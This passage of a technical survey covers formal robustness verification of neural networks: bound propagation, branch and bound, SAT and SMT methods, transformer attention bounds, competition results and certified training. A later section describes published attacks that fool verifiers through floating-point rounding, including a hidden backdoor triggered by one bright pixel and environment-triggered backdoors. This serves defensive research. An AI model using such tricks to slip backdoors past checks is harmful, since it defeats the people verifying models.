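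Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with plain bound propagation is incomplete, because it can still fail to reach an answer after it has split every ReLU and has no neurons left to split. They therefore called a linear programming (LP) solver on the cases that bound propagation couldn't resolve, since a linear program keeps the split conditions as constraints. They also proved that completeness needs only a limited number of these calls, to detect fully split cases whose conditions no input satisfies.

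β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, builds the condition into the bound itself. Where x1 ≥ 0, subtracting β·x1 cannot raise the margin, as long as β is zero or positive. In this case, then,

m ≥ 1 + x1 − x2 − β·x1 = 1 + (1 − β)·x1 − x2.

With β = 1 the x1 terms cancel and the bound is 0.2, even when the minimum is over the whole square. For a condition such as x1 < 0, the method adds β·x1 instead. β is a Lagrange multiplier. Any permitted values of the slopes α and multipliers β give a valid bound, so gradient ascent can tune them together on a GPU.

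The multipliers can also show that a case contains no inputs. For example, a network might have two neurons whose inputs are x1 and x1 − 0.1, and a case might require x1 < 0 and x1 − 0.1 ≥ 0. No input satisfies both conditions. If both multipliers equal β, the added terms are β·x1 − β·(x1 − 0.1), which equals 0.1·β. The bound therefore rises without limit as β grows, which can happen only if the case is empty.

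These methods examine more cases but need much less computation to bound each one. Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with one that used BaBSR and an LP solver, on CIFAR-10 networks with a one-hour limit per problem. On the deepest network, the LP-based verifier averaged 365 cases and 2,855 seconds per problem, and ran out of time on 54% of them. Their own verifier averaged 1,439 cases and 82 seconds, and ran out of time on 1.6%. Part of the advantage comes from hardware, because their program bounded 200 cases at once on a GPU and the LP solver could not. Wang and colleagues later reported a verifier up to a thousand times as fast as LP-based branch and bound.

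### Cutting planes

The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately, so it can't express facts that link two neurons. A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that all of the network's real behaviour satisfies and that rules out some of the behaviour the relaxation allows but the network can't produce.

For the small network, adding x2 to x1 can raise the ReLU's output by at most ε, so

a2 ≤ a1 + ε.

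The false point that prevented a proof at radius 0.8, a1 = 0 and a2 = 1.2, violates this constraint. Substituting the constraint into the margin gives m ≥ 1 + 2a1 − a1 − ε = 1 + a1 − ε, which is at least 1 − ε. This one cut therefore gives the exact minimum, and the verifier proves robustness at 0.8 without splitting.

Finding a useful cut is harder with thousands of neurons, and each cut makes every later bound slower to compute. α,β-CROWN includes two cut methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. Cuts complement branching because a tighter bound settles a case earlier, so the verifier doesn't have to search the subcases below it.

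### Mixed-integer programming

Another approach is to give the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each undecided ReLU, the encoding adds a variable d that is either 0 or 1, along with these constraints:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, and a ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

If d = 0, the constraints force a = 0, and if d = 1, they force a = z, so the encoding is exact. If the solver allows fractional values of d, the constraints reduce to the triangle relaxation. Commercial solvers start from that relaxation and then use their own branching and cuts. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses this approach for smaller networks, after α-CROWN has narrowed the ranges l and u.

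### SMT solving and clause learning

Some of the first practical verifiers came from research on automated logic. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic, or proves that none exist. *Reluplex* (2017) extended such a solver to ReLUs and applied it to the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou is its successor.

The algorithm builds on simplex, the classic method for linear programs. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input and repairs these mismatches as it proceeds. Suppose it searches for an input with m ≤ 0 on the small network at radius 1.2. It might start with x1 = x2 = a1 = 0 and a2 = 1, which makes m zero. But x1 + x2 is 0, so a2 should be 0 too. Raising x2 to 1 repairs the mismatch, and (0, 1) is a genuine counterexample. At radius 0.8 the same repair fails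 because x2 cannot reach 1. Raising x1 to 0.2 instead raises a1 and therefore the margin. If repairs keep failing, the solver splits on the sign of a ReLU's input. The algorithm's efficiency came mainly from often avoiding such splits.

Ehlers's tool, Planet, combines a linear program with a SAT solver, a program that handles true-or-false choices. The SAT solver chooses a sign for each neuron's input, and the linear program checks whether the choices are possible. Planet also uses the negated property to tighten its ranges. On the small network at radius 0.8, this would prove robustness before Planet tried any case. A counterexample would need m ≤ 0, so a2 would have to be at least 1. The triangle's upper side then requires x1 + x2 to be at least 0.4. The ReLU is therefore no longer undecided, and without its relaxation the linear program has no solution.

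When a set of choices turns out to be impossible, the SAT solver records a clause that forbids it from then on. In the earlier example with inputs x1 and x1 − 0.1, the clause would rule out "x1 negative and x1 − 0.1 positive" whatever signs the other neurons have, which removes a quarter of all sign combinations. Shorter clauses remove more combinations, so Ehlers included a step that looks for the few choices responsible for a conflict. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) notes that Reluplex also uses conflict analysis, although Planet's relaxation is tighter. NeuralSAT, a current verifier, combines clause learning with GPU-based bounds, which replace much of the older arithmetic.

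### Zonotopes and star sets

Reachability methods compute a set that contains all possible outputs and check whether it includes any forbidden ones. Intervals are the crudest example, since their sets are boxes. A zonotope is a more flexible shape that can represent how neurons depend on shared inputs, because it describes each neuron as a constant plus multiples of common variables that range from −1 to 1. On the small network, x1 becomes ε·e1 and x2 becomes ε·e2, so x1 + x2 becomes ε·e1 + ε·e2, which preserves the dependence on x1.

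An undecided ReLU adds a new variable to cover the approximation error. In the standard construction this amounts to parallel lines above and below the ReLU. For the small network the resulting margin is

m = 1 + 0.5ε·(e1 − e2 + e3 − e4),

whose minimum is 1 − 2ε. Zonotopes therefore do no better than intervals here, though in deeper networks they usually gain from keeping track of shared inputs. CORA and PyRAT both use them, with splitting to refine the result.

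A star set adds linear constraints to the common variables, so it can represent the part of a region on one side of a split. The exact version splits the set at each undecided ReLU. For the small network, the square becomes four polygons, one for each combination of signs, and the lowest margin over them is 1 − ε. NNV and nnenum use star sets. When a property fails, NNV can construct the complete set of counterexamples. At radius 1.2, that set would be the two thin triangles next to (0, 1.2).

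### Time limits

A complete verifier that uses branch and bound on a ReLU network eventually finishes, because it runs out of neurons to split, but it may take a very long time. Splitting n undecided neurons can produce up to 2^n cases. With 60 such neurons, a verifier that closed a million cases per second could need more than 36,000 years. Good bounds usually close most cases long before that, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

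Every practical verifier therefore has a time limit. De Palma and colleagues give a version of branch and bound that checks the time before each split and returns "unknown" once the limit is reached. VNN-COMP allows six hours in total for a typical benchmark, or 3.6 minutes per problem for a set of 100. Even with an hour per problem, Xu and colleagues ran out of time on 13% of the hardest problems for the smallest of their three networks.

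If a verifier times out, its work can still be useful, because the lowest bound among the remaining cases is a valid bound on the margin. But if that bound is negative, the result is as inconclusive as an incomplete verifier's. On the small network at radius 0.8, α-CROWN followed by a timeout gives "unknown", even though one more split would have completed the proof.

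## Why verification does not scale to large models

The argument that large models are out of reach for verifiers has four premises:

1. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every network.
2. Bounds that relax one neuron at a time can only be so tight, however much computing power is available.
3. Splitting removes the looseness, but each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases.
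4. Large models tend to have more undecided ReLUs, and many contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

If these explanations are right, a verifier will usually run out of time on a large model unless the region is very small or the model was trained to be easy to verify. NP-completeness and the limit on tightness are theorems. How fast the cases multiply depends on the network, so the evidence on this comes mainly from experiments.

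### NP-completeness

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of them, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

The standard example is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables (literals) with "or". An example is "p or not q or r". To turn a clause into a neuron, write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not q" has the value 1 − q. The neuron is

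ReLU(1 − sum of literals) = ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r) = ReLU(q − p − r).

If at least one literal is true, the sum is at least 1 and the neuron outputs 0. If all three are false, it outputs 1. Adding the outputs for all the clauses gives the number of false clauses, which is 0 exactly when the formula is true.

The inputs of a network are real numbers, however, and setting every variable to 0.5 makes each sum 1.5, so every clause neuron outputs zero even for a formula that nobody can satisfy. The encoding therefore needs a second output to rule out fractions. For each variable x between 0 and 1, it adds

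ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which equals the smaller of x and 1 − x and is zero only at 0 and 1. An input that makes both totals zero is a satisfying assignment. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs only c + 2v ReLUs in one hidden layer, so a fast verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

The problem is also in NP. The sign of each ReLU's input is enough evidence that a counterexample exists, because a linear program can then quickly find an input that produces those signs and breaks the property. In general, no comparably short evidence is known for showing that a property holds.

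NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any particular image classifier is hard to verify. Many individual problems are easy. The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with 2 to 100 variables, as ReLU network verification problems. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools, including α,β-CROWN, answered all 100 correctly.

### Decision trees and tree ensembles

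Other kinds of model differ widely in how hard they are to verify. A linear classifier is trivial to verify, because its lowest margin within ℓ∞ distance ε of an input is the margin at that input minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

A single decision tree is also easy to verify. It applies a series of tests, such as "x1 > 0.5", and ends at a leaf that gives the class. The inputs that reach a leaf form a box, so the verifier only has to check whether the box of any leaf with the wrong class overlaps the region. For a tree with 1,000 leaves, that takes at most 1,000 box comparisons.

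Random forests and gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, which makes the problem NP-complete again. A tree with four leaves can encode the clause "p or not q or r" by testing the three variables in turn and outputting 1 only if all three literals are false. With one such tree per clause, the sum of the outputs is zero for some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Trees compare each variable with a threshold, so the reduction also works for fractional inputs. A verifier for an ensemble has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree, and 100 trees with four leaves each have 4^100 combinations, although many of them contradict each other.

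### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle relaxation is the smallest convex shape that contains a ReLU's graph between the lower and upper limits on its input. Any method that gives each neuron its own convex constraints can therefore do no better than the triangle with the same limits. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, credits this result, called the convex relaxation barrier, to Salman and colleagues.

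On the small network m(x1, x2) = 1 + 2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2), the triangle relaxation proves robustness at (0, 0) only below radius 2/3, although the network is robust at every radius below 1. No method based on this relaxation can close that gap without splitting the problem into cases, whatever slopes or solver it uses.

Constraints that link several neurons can get past the barrier, as the cut a2 ≤ a1 + ε does for the small network. But describing exactly how all the neurons in a layer depend on each other can require exponentially many constraints, so verifiers add only a few and use splitting for the rest.

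### How the cases multiply

Suppose a larger network sums the margins of n copies of the small network, each with its own two features. At radius 0.8, every copy has a true minimum of 0.2 and a triangle bound of −0.2. The larger network is robust with a margin of 0.2n, but the verifier starts from a bound of −0.2n.

Splitting on the sign of x1 + x2 in one copy raises that copy's bound from −0.2 to 0.2 in one half and to 1 in the other. The total therefore rises by 0.4 or by 1.2, and a case closes once the gains along its path exceed 0.2n. Counting the closed cases gives:

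| Copies | Undecided ReLUs | Cases in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 13 |
| 20 | 40 | 88 |
| 50 | 100 | 27,201 |
| 100 | 200 | about 384 million |

The network with 100 copies has only about 500 non-zero weights. A person would notice that the copies do not interact and check each one separately, with two cases per copy. A verifier that misses this structure has to check every combination of cases. Real networks seldom divide so cleanly into independent parts.

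The number of undecided ReLUs depends on both the function a network computes and how the network computes it. ReluSplitter, a program that generates competition problems, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided ReLUs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the same property is then harder to verify.

### Transformers and language models

Language models and many recent image classifiers are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between them. To update one token, an attention head computes a score for each token it can read. A function called softmax turns the scores s1, …, sK into positive weights that add up to 1:

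a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K)).

Attention computes a score for each token it reads, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values. Each score is the dot product of the query of the token being updated and the key of the token being read. If both tokens can change, the verifier has to bound products of changing quantities as well as the softmax.

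*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves part of this problem exactly. It finds the lowest possible weighted average when each token has a fixed value and a score within a known range. The minimum occurs with every score at one end of its range, which leaves 2^K combinations for K tokens. Tokens with low values should have their highest scores and the others their lowest, so after sorting by value only the cut-off is unknown, and K + 1 combinations remain. For example, suppose three tokens have values 1, 2 and 5 and scores between −1 and 1. Raising only the first score to 1 gives the minimum average, 1.53. Raising the first two gives 1.72, and raising none or all three gives 2.67.

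No method that uses only the score ranges can give a tighter bound than the exact calculation. Adding this calculation to a CROWN-style verifier helped most on a small attention model with 16 tokens that only separates handwritten zeros from ones. The share of correctly classified images with a proof at radius 0.03 rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. A prompt for a language model can easily have thousands of tokens, but on synthetic attention problems at radius 0.02, the improved verifier proved 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more.

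Branch and bound did not make verification practical for these models. In the same experiments, it took 268 to 395 seconds per problem, while the exact softmax method took less than a tenth of a second and did as well or better.

Ataei traces the main difficulty to the products of queries and keys. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can compute an attention head's exact worst case quickly. If the query can vary and the tokens lie in boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Once the scores can move by a constant amount, even a good approximation is hard to compute. Ataei also proves a counterpart of the convex relaxation barrier for attention. A method that bounds one operation at a time adds up the worst case of each, even though there may be no single input that produces them all.

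To avoid this loss, Ataei's method treats the scores and values jointly. Its error shrinks with the square of the radius, so halving the radius cuts the error to about a quarter. Tests covered all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. The new bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. This is an advance on a trained language model, but each result covers only one head and small changes to its input. It can bound how much that head directly contributes to the difference between two logits. It doesn't prove that the model's next word stays the same, because the change also passes through the other heads and layers.

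Other researchers apply general verifiers to language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA and gives NP-hardness as the reason verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) is motivated by attacks that swap words for synonyms. As with paraphrases in safeNLP, a proof covers only the synonyms whose embeddings lie inside the region.

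### What the 2026 competition results show

VNN-COMP gives the broadest comparison of current verifiers. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools for 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), and SuperSimple, the minimal tool that never splits, solved 1,551 (46%).

SuperSimple falls behind α,β-CROWN mostly on proofs. It found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Splitting and tighter bounds therefore matter a great deal. SuperSimple's results also show which benchmarks have become too easy. It solved 149 of the 150 problems in a benchmark on malware classification.

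The 94% is not evidence that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks people use. Almost a third of the problems come from safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. The proofs do not cover the much larger language model that turns sentences into these inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 safeNLP problems, and without them its share falls to 91%.

The problems are also selected. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and proposers choose networks and regions with the time limit in mind. In one robotics benchmark, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Selection can also make a benchmark harder, as when the α,β-CROWN team removed from its CIFAR-100 benchmark problems that basic CROWN could solve.

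Time limits affect the results too. The ACAS Xu problems originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, which is clear progress on networks with 300 neurons. The limit also excludes problems that would need a week of computation from the competition.

Comparing the share of problems solved across years would be misleading because the problems change. The main track had 12 benchmarks in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*) and 16 in 2025 (Kaulen and colleagues).

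The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. These properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 pixel values. VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, but a small enough change leaves nearly all of them decided. If only one in a thousand were undecided, about 13,600 would still remain, so success on these 18 properties does not carry over to larger changes. Two other benchmarks include networks with more than 60 million parameters, but only two inputs vary in one and five in the other.

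The vision transformers in the competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, about a thousandth the size of GPT-2 small. Their developers reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible, and the networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At radius 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties within 100 seconds each. The other 77 make up more than a third of all the problems it failed to solve in the competition, although these transformers account for only 6% of the competition's problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200. That result needs independent confirmation, because the benchmark's designers had removed the problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed.

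Developers can also adapt their tools to competition benchmarks in advance, an advantage that ordinary users lack. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers from the research literature. On the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, at least one of the three GPU-based tools solved 2,364 of 2,500 problems at radius 0.012, but only 1,048 were solved by all three. Of the 2,364 answers, 2,262 were "refuted" and 102 were "proved". A high share of solved problems can therefore mean mainly that most of the networks were not robust.

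### Certified training and its cost in accuracy

Developers can also change the network to suit the verifier. Consider another small network,

m′(x1, x2) = 1 + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2).

Within distance ε of (0, 0), the lowest margin is 1 − ε for both m and m′. Interval bounds give only 1 − 2ε for m, but they give exactly 1 − ε for m′ because its two neurons share no input. The two networks are equally robust at this point, but m′ is much easier to verify.

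Certified training is meant to produce networks of this kind. In the simplest form, the training program computes interval bounds for a box around each training image and adjusts the weights to raise the lower bound on the margin. A widely used variant, MTL-IBP, combines this objective with one based on attacks, because training on interval bounds alone tends to restrict the network too much.

Konstantin Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train six networks for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report standard accuracy, which is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, which is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved robustness. CNN-7 is a seven-layer network.

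| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

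Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out. Each ran for 1,000 seconds, so the verifier used about 35 days of computation on tasks it did not solve.

Timeouts can make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the ordinary network. But if every image that timed out were robust, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the ordinary network. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier is too slow to determine whether it is.

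The loss of accuracy is largest at radius 8/255, where the certified networks misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images. The attack-trained network in the Background section has 93.6% standard accuracy and an estimated robust accuracy of 75.28% at the same radius. The networks differ in more than their training method, and attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Even so, a developer who wants proofs at this radius has to accept a much less accurate classifier.

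### Randomised smoothing and conformal methods

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internal structure. It builds a new classifier that adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. If that class has probability p, which must be above one half, the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same within ℓ2 distance

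σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58. For a CIFAR-10 image, the largest ℓ∞ box inside that ball has a radius of about 2.7/255.

The method works for a network of any size because it only has to run the network. The exact value of p is unknown, so the program estimates it from samples. If all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and certifying one input takes 100,000 runs of the network. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is usually less accurate than the original because it must classify noisy images.

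Conformal methods give a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. The program draws random inputs from the region, records the network's outputs and computes a set of outputs that should contain the result for a new random input with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV uses such a method because it scales better to larger networks and inputs.

On the small network at radius 1.2, for example, more than 99% of random inputs keep class A, but an attacker can still choose (0, 1.2). A probability over random inputs is useful if the disturbances are random, as with some sensor noise, but it gives little protection against somebody who searches for a failure.

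### Faster hardware

GPUs have made verifiers much faster, and the best tools in the competition use them. König's results suggest how much GPUs help on ordinary networks. On the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, the five CPU-based tools together solved 972 of the 2,500 problems and produced 26 proofs, while the three GPU-based tools solved 2,364 and produced 102 proofs. Hardware explains only part of the difference, because the GPU-based tools also use different algorithms.

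Faster computers help less when the number of cases grows exponentially. In the example with copies of the small network, each added copy multiplies the number of cases by about 1.21, so a computer a thousand times as fast could handle about 36 more copies in the same time. If every undecided ReLU doubled the number of cases, that computer could handle only about ten more ReLUs.

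## When a proof about real numbers fails for the running program

When a verifier fails on a large model, it has usually run out of time, but it can also finish and give a wrong answer. One cause of wrong answers is rounding. Most of the methods described so far treat a network as a function of real numbers, with exact arithmetic. Computers instead use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after almost every operation, so a proof about real numbers may not hold for the running program.

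### Three versions of one network

The usual format for neural networks is 32-bit floating point, which keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. Adding 1 therefore has no effect, and the result of a sum depends on its order:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

One set of weights can therefore stand for three different objects:

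- The network over the real numbers, which most verifiers analyse.
- The network in one fixed implementation, with a stated number format, library and order of summation. Its outputs are definite, so a verifier can in principle reason about them.
- The network as deployed. GPUs split long sums among many processors, libraries use different algorithms for the same layer, and a small device may store numbers in 16 bits. ONNX, the file format that VNN-COMP uses for networks, does not necessarily fix the order of operations, so the same file can give different outputs on different machines.

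The small network shows the gap if its formula includes a large constant that cancels:

m(x1, x2) = 5,000,000 + 1 + 2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2) − 5,000,000

Over the real numbers this is the same function as before, and it is robust at (0, 0) at every radius below 1. But near 5,000,000, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.5 apart. At (0, 0.79), a program that works from left to right rounds 5,000,000.21 to 5,000,000, so it gets a margin of 0 instead of 0.21 and predicts B. At (0.12, 0.64), two rounding errors add up, and a true margin of 0.48 also becomes 0. This program is robust only at radii below 0.625. A program that cancels the two large constants first makes errors of less than a millionth.

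### Attacks on complete verifiers

Rounding errors in verifiers were known before anyone exploited them. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) mentions that Reluplex and MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, had occasionally given wrong results on large benchmarks. Two groups then showed how to cause such errors deliberately.

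In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network around a sum like the one above. They used constants above 2^53 because MIPVerify's solvers work with 64-bit numbers. The program that runs the network adds the terms in an order that gives the right result. The solver adds them in an order set by its own heuristics and loses the 1. MIPVerify then reports that every input has the same class, although both classes occur. This happened with three solvers at all 8,500 parameter settings the group tried.

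Anyone who inspects the weights would notice numbers that large, so Zombori and colleagues spread them over up to 50 layers. This brings the typical weight down to about 2, and the attack still worked on more than 95% of these networks. They also built the trick into a handwritten-digit classifier as a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger. The trigger was a slightly bright pixel in the top left corner, and the verifier missed the backdoor completely. A very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, but they conjecture that other numerical attacks are possible.

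Jia and Rinard left the network alone and searched for inputs instead. They took image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and proceeded in three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove robustness.
2. Use the verifier to find the input in the region where the margin is almost zero.
3. Change the pixels of that input at random by less than a millionth, until rounding errors push the computed margin below zero.

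The result is a pair of images that refutes the proof. Jia and Rinard found such pairs for several ways of computing the same layers in the machine-learning library PyTorch, on both CPUs and GPUs. Each implementation rounds differently, so each needed its own search. They also proved that every continuous network that is robust somewhere and predicts more than one class has borderline inputs. For any positive threshold, some input has a lowest margin that is positive but below that threshold.

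### Backdoors that respond to the machine

In 2025 Szász and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by the execution environment, such as the order of summation or the precision of the arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) cites this work to support the point that a mismatch between assumed and actual arithmetic undermines any verifier.

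A neuron that computes the sum from the start of this section, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000, outputs 0 on one machine and 1 on another, and later layers can use that output as a switch. A verifier that works in 64 bits gets exactly 1, the correct value for the real-number network. The verifier is therefore sound in the textbook sense, but its answer excludes the 0 that a 32-bit program produces. Testing the network on the developer's computer will not reveal the problem if that computer also gives 1.

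### Certificates with slack

MIPVerify computes the lowest margin exactly, so its result leaves no slack for rounding error. A cruder method might be safer because it underestimates robustness. Murray tested this idea on Lipschitz-based certification. The certifier computes a constant L such that the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, and it certifies an input at radius ε if the margin at that input exceeds L·ε. The small network has L = 2, so at (0, 0) the certifier can certify only radii below 0.5, which is half the true limit.

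The target was a formally verified certifier that does its own calculations in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. Murray ran three experiments on the certifier's MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks, measuring distance in the ℓ2 norm.

The first search was for any false certificate, and Murray stopped it after it had turned up 30 per network. The radii of these certificates were between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, far too small to matter in practice. With 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

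The second used ordinary test images at the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 for the three networks. An attack searched around every certified image for another valid image that the 32-bit program classifies differently, and found none.

For the third, Murray altered the weights, adding a constant of a million or more in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates. It also refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on the altered Fashion MNIST network and 370 (7.9%) on the altered CIFAR-10 network. These are minimum counts, since the attack can miss counterexamples.

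A larger L would not solve the problem. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are, so no constant bounds the change per unit of distance. Murray keeps L for the real-number network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. The certifier accepts an input x only if

computed margin at x − L·ε − (E1 + E2) > 0,

where E1 limits the rounding error at x and E2 limits it at every other input in the region. The argument needs both. It goes from the computed margin at x to the real one, then to the real margin at another input, and finally to the computed margin there.

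The first version of this check assumes the worst rounding error at every layer. A second version, for use before release, also runs the network in 64 bits and measures the actual size of the errors and intermediate values. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier proves robust.

| Network | Radius | Accuracy | Real-number proof | Worst-case rounding | Measured rounding |
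|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 71.91 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 0.3 | 83.07 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 0.3 | 83.59 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where inputs are about 207 times as large as ε, compared with 35 times for the 62-character task. This ratio matters because rounding errors grow with the size of the input values, while the certificate only has to cover changes of size ε. Network size does not explain the difference, since the 62-character network has the same architecture and loses less than one point.

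The new certifier rejected all the false certificates from the earlier experiments. On the altered networks it certified nothing at the standard radii, and in 16-bit arithmetic it certified nothing on any network. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-time calculation for each network that takes a few minutes at most.

### Outward rounding and other remedies

Verifiers that use bounds can account for their own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which is called outward rounding. In 32 bits, 100,000,000 + 1 then lies between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves a range from 0 to 8. This range contains the true value and both computed ones, but it is wide. If the verifier works in 64 bits, or cancels the large numbers first, the range shrinks to exactly 1 and no longer covers the 32-bit program. Outward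 rounding, as used in PyRAT, therefore covers the verifier's own arithmetic, but covering the network's arithmetic also requires an allowance for rounding error in every operation the deployed program performs, at that program's precision.

ERAN, an older verifier, makes such allowances for rounding, and they build up quickly. Murray ran its GPU version on the five image networks above, with a smaller region around each input. In 32-bit mode, it proved robustness for 90.46% of the MNIST images but for at most 0.02% of the images on each of the other four networks. Even with a more generous setting that undercounts the rounding, it proved robustness for 3.00% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 41.26% for the real-number network.

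A mixed-integer program can also include rounding. FMIPVerify lets each rounded result lie anywhere in an interval around the exact value and passes the resulting constraints to the solver. This keeps more of the precision of an exact method but makes the problems harder to solve. The tests used images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. The solver's own rounding also remains a source of error. Jia and Rinard note that exact or conservative solvers exist, but these performed poorly, and at the time nobody had applied them to neural networks.

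Jia and Rinard also suggest making the network compute with integers. Integer sums are exact as long as they stay in range, so the order of addition no longer matters. The developer has to quantise the network, which can reduce its accuracy, and the verifier has to analyse the quantised version.

### Verifying the C code

Another option is to verify the program itself. A neural network can be translated into C, and software verifiers can already analyze C code, including its floating-point operations. The resulting proof applies to one fixed implementation.

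Rounding can break even very simple properties in the running program. Over the real numbers, the SoftSign activation, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, so a correct proof that SoftSign is monotone over the real numbers does not hold for the program.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* presents NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 C programs of this kind with known answers. The stated property holds in 450 of them and fails in 462. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The study ran eight software verifiers with a limit of 900 seconds of processor time per problem. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer on the rest.

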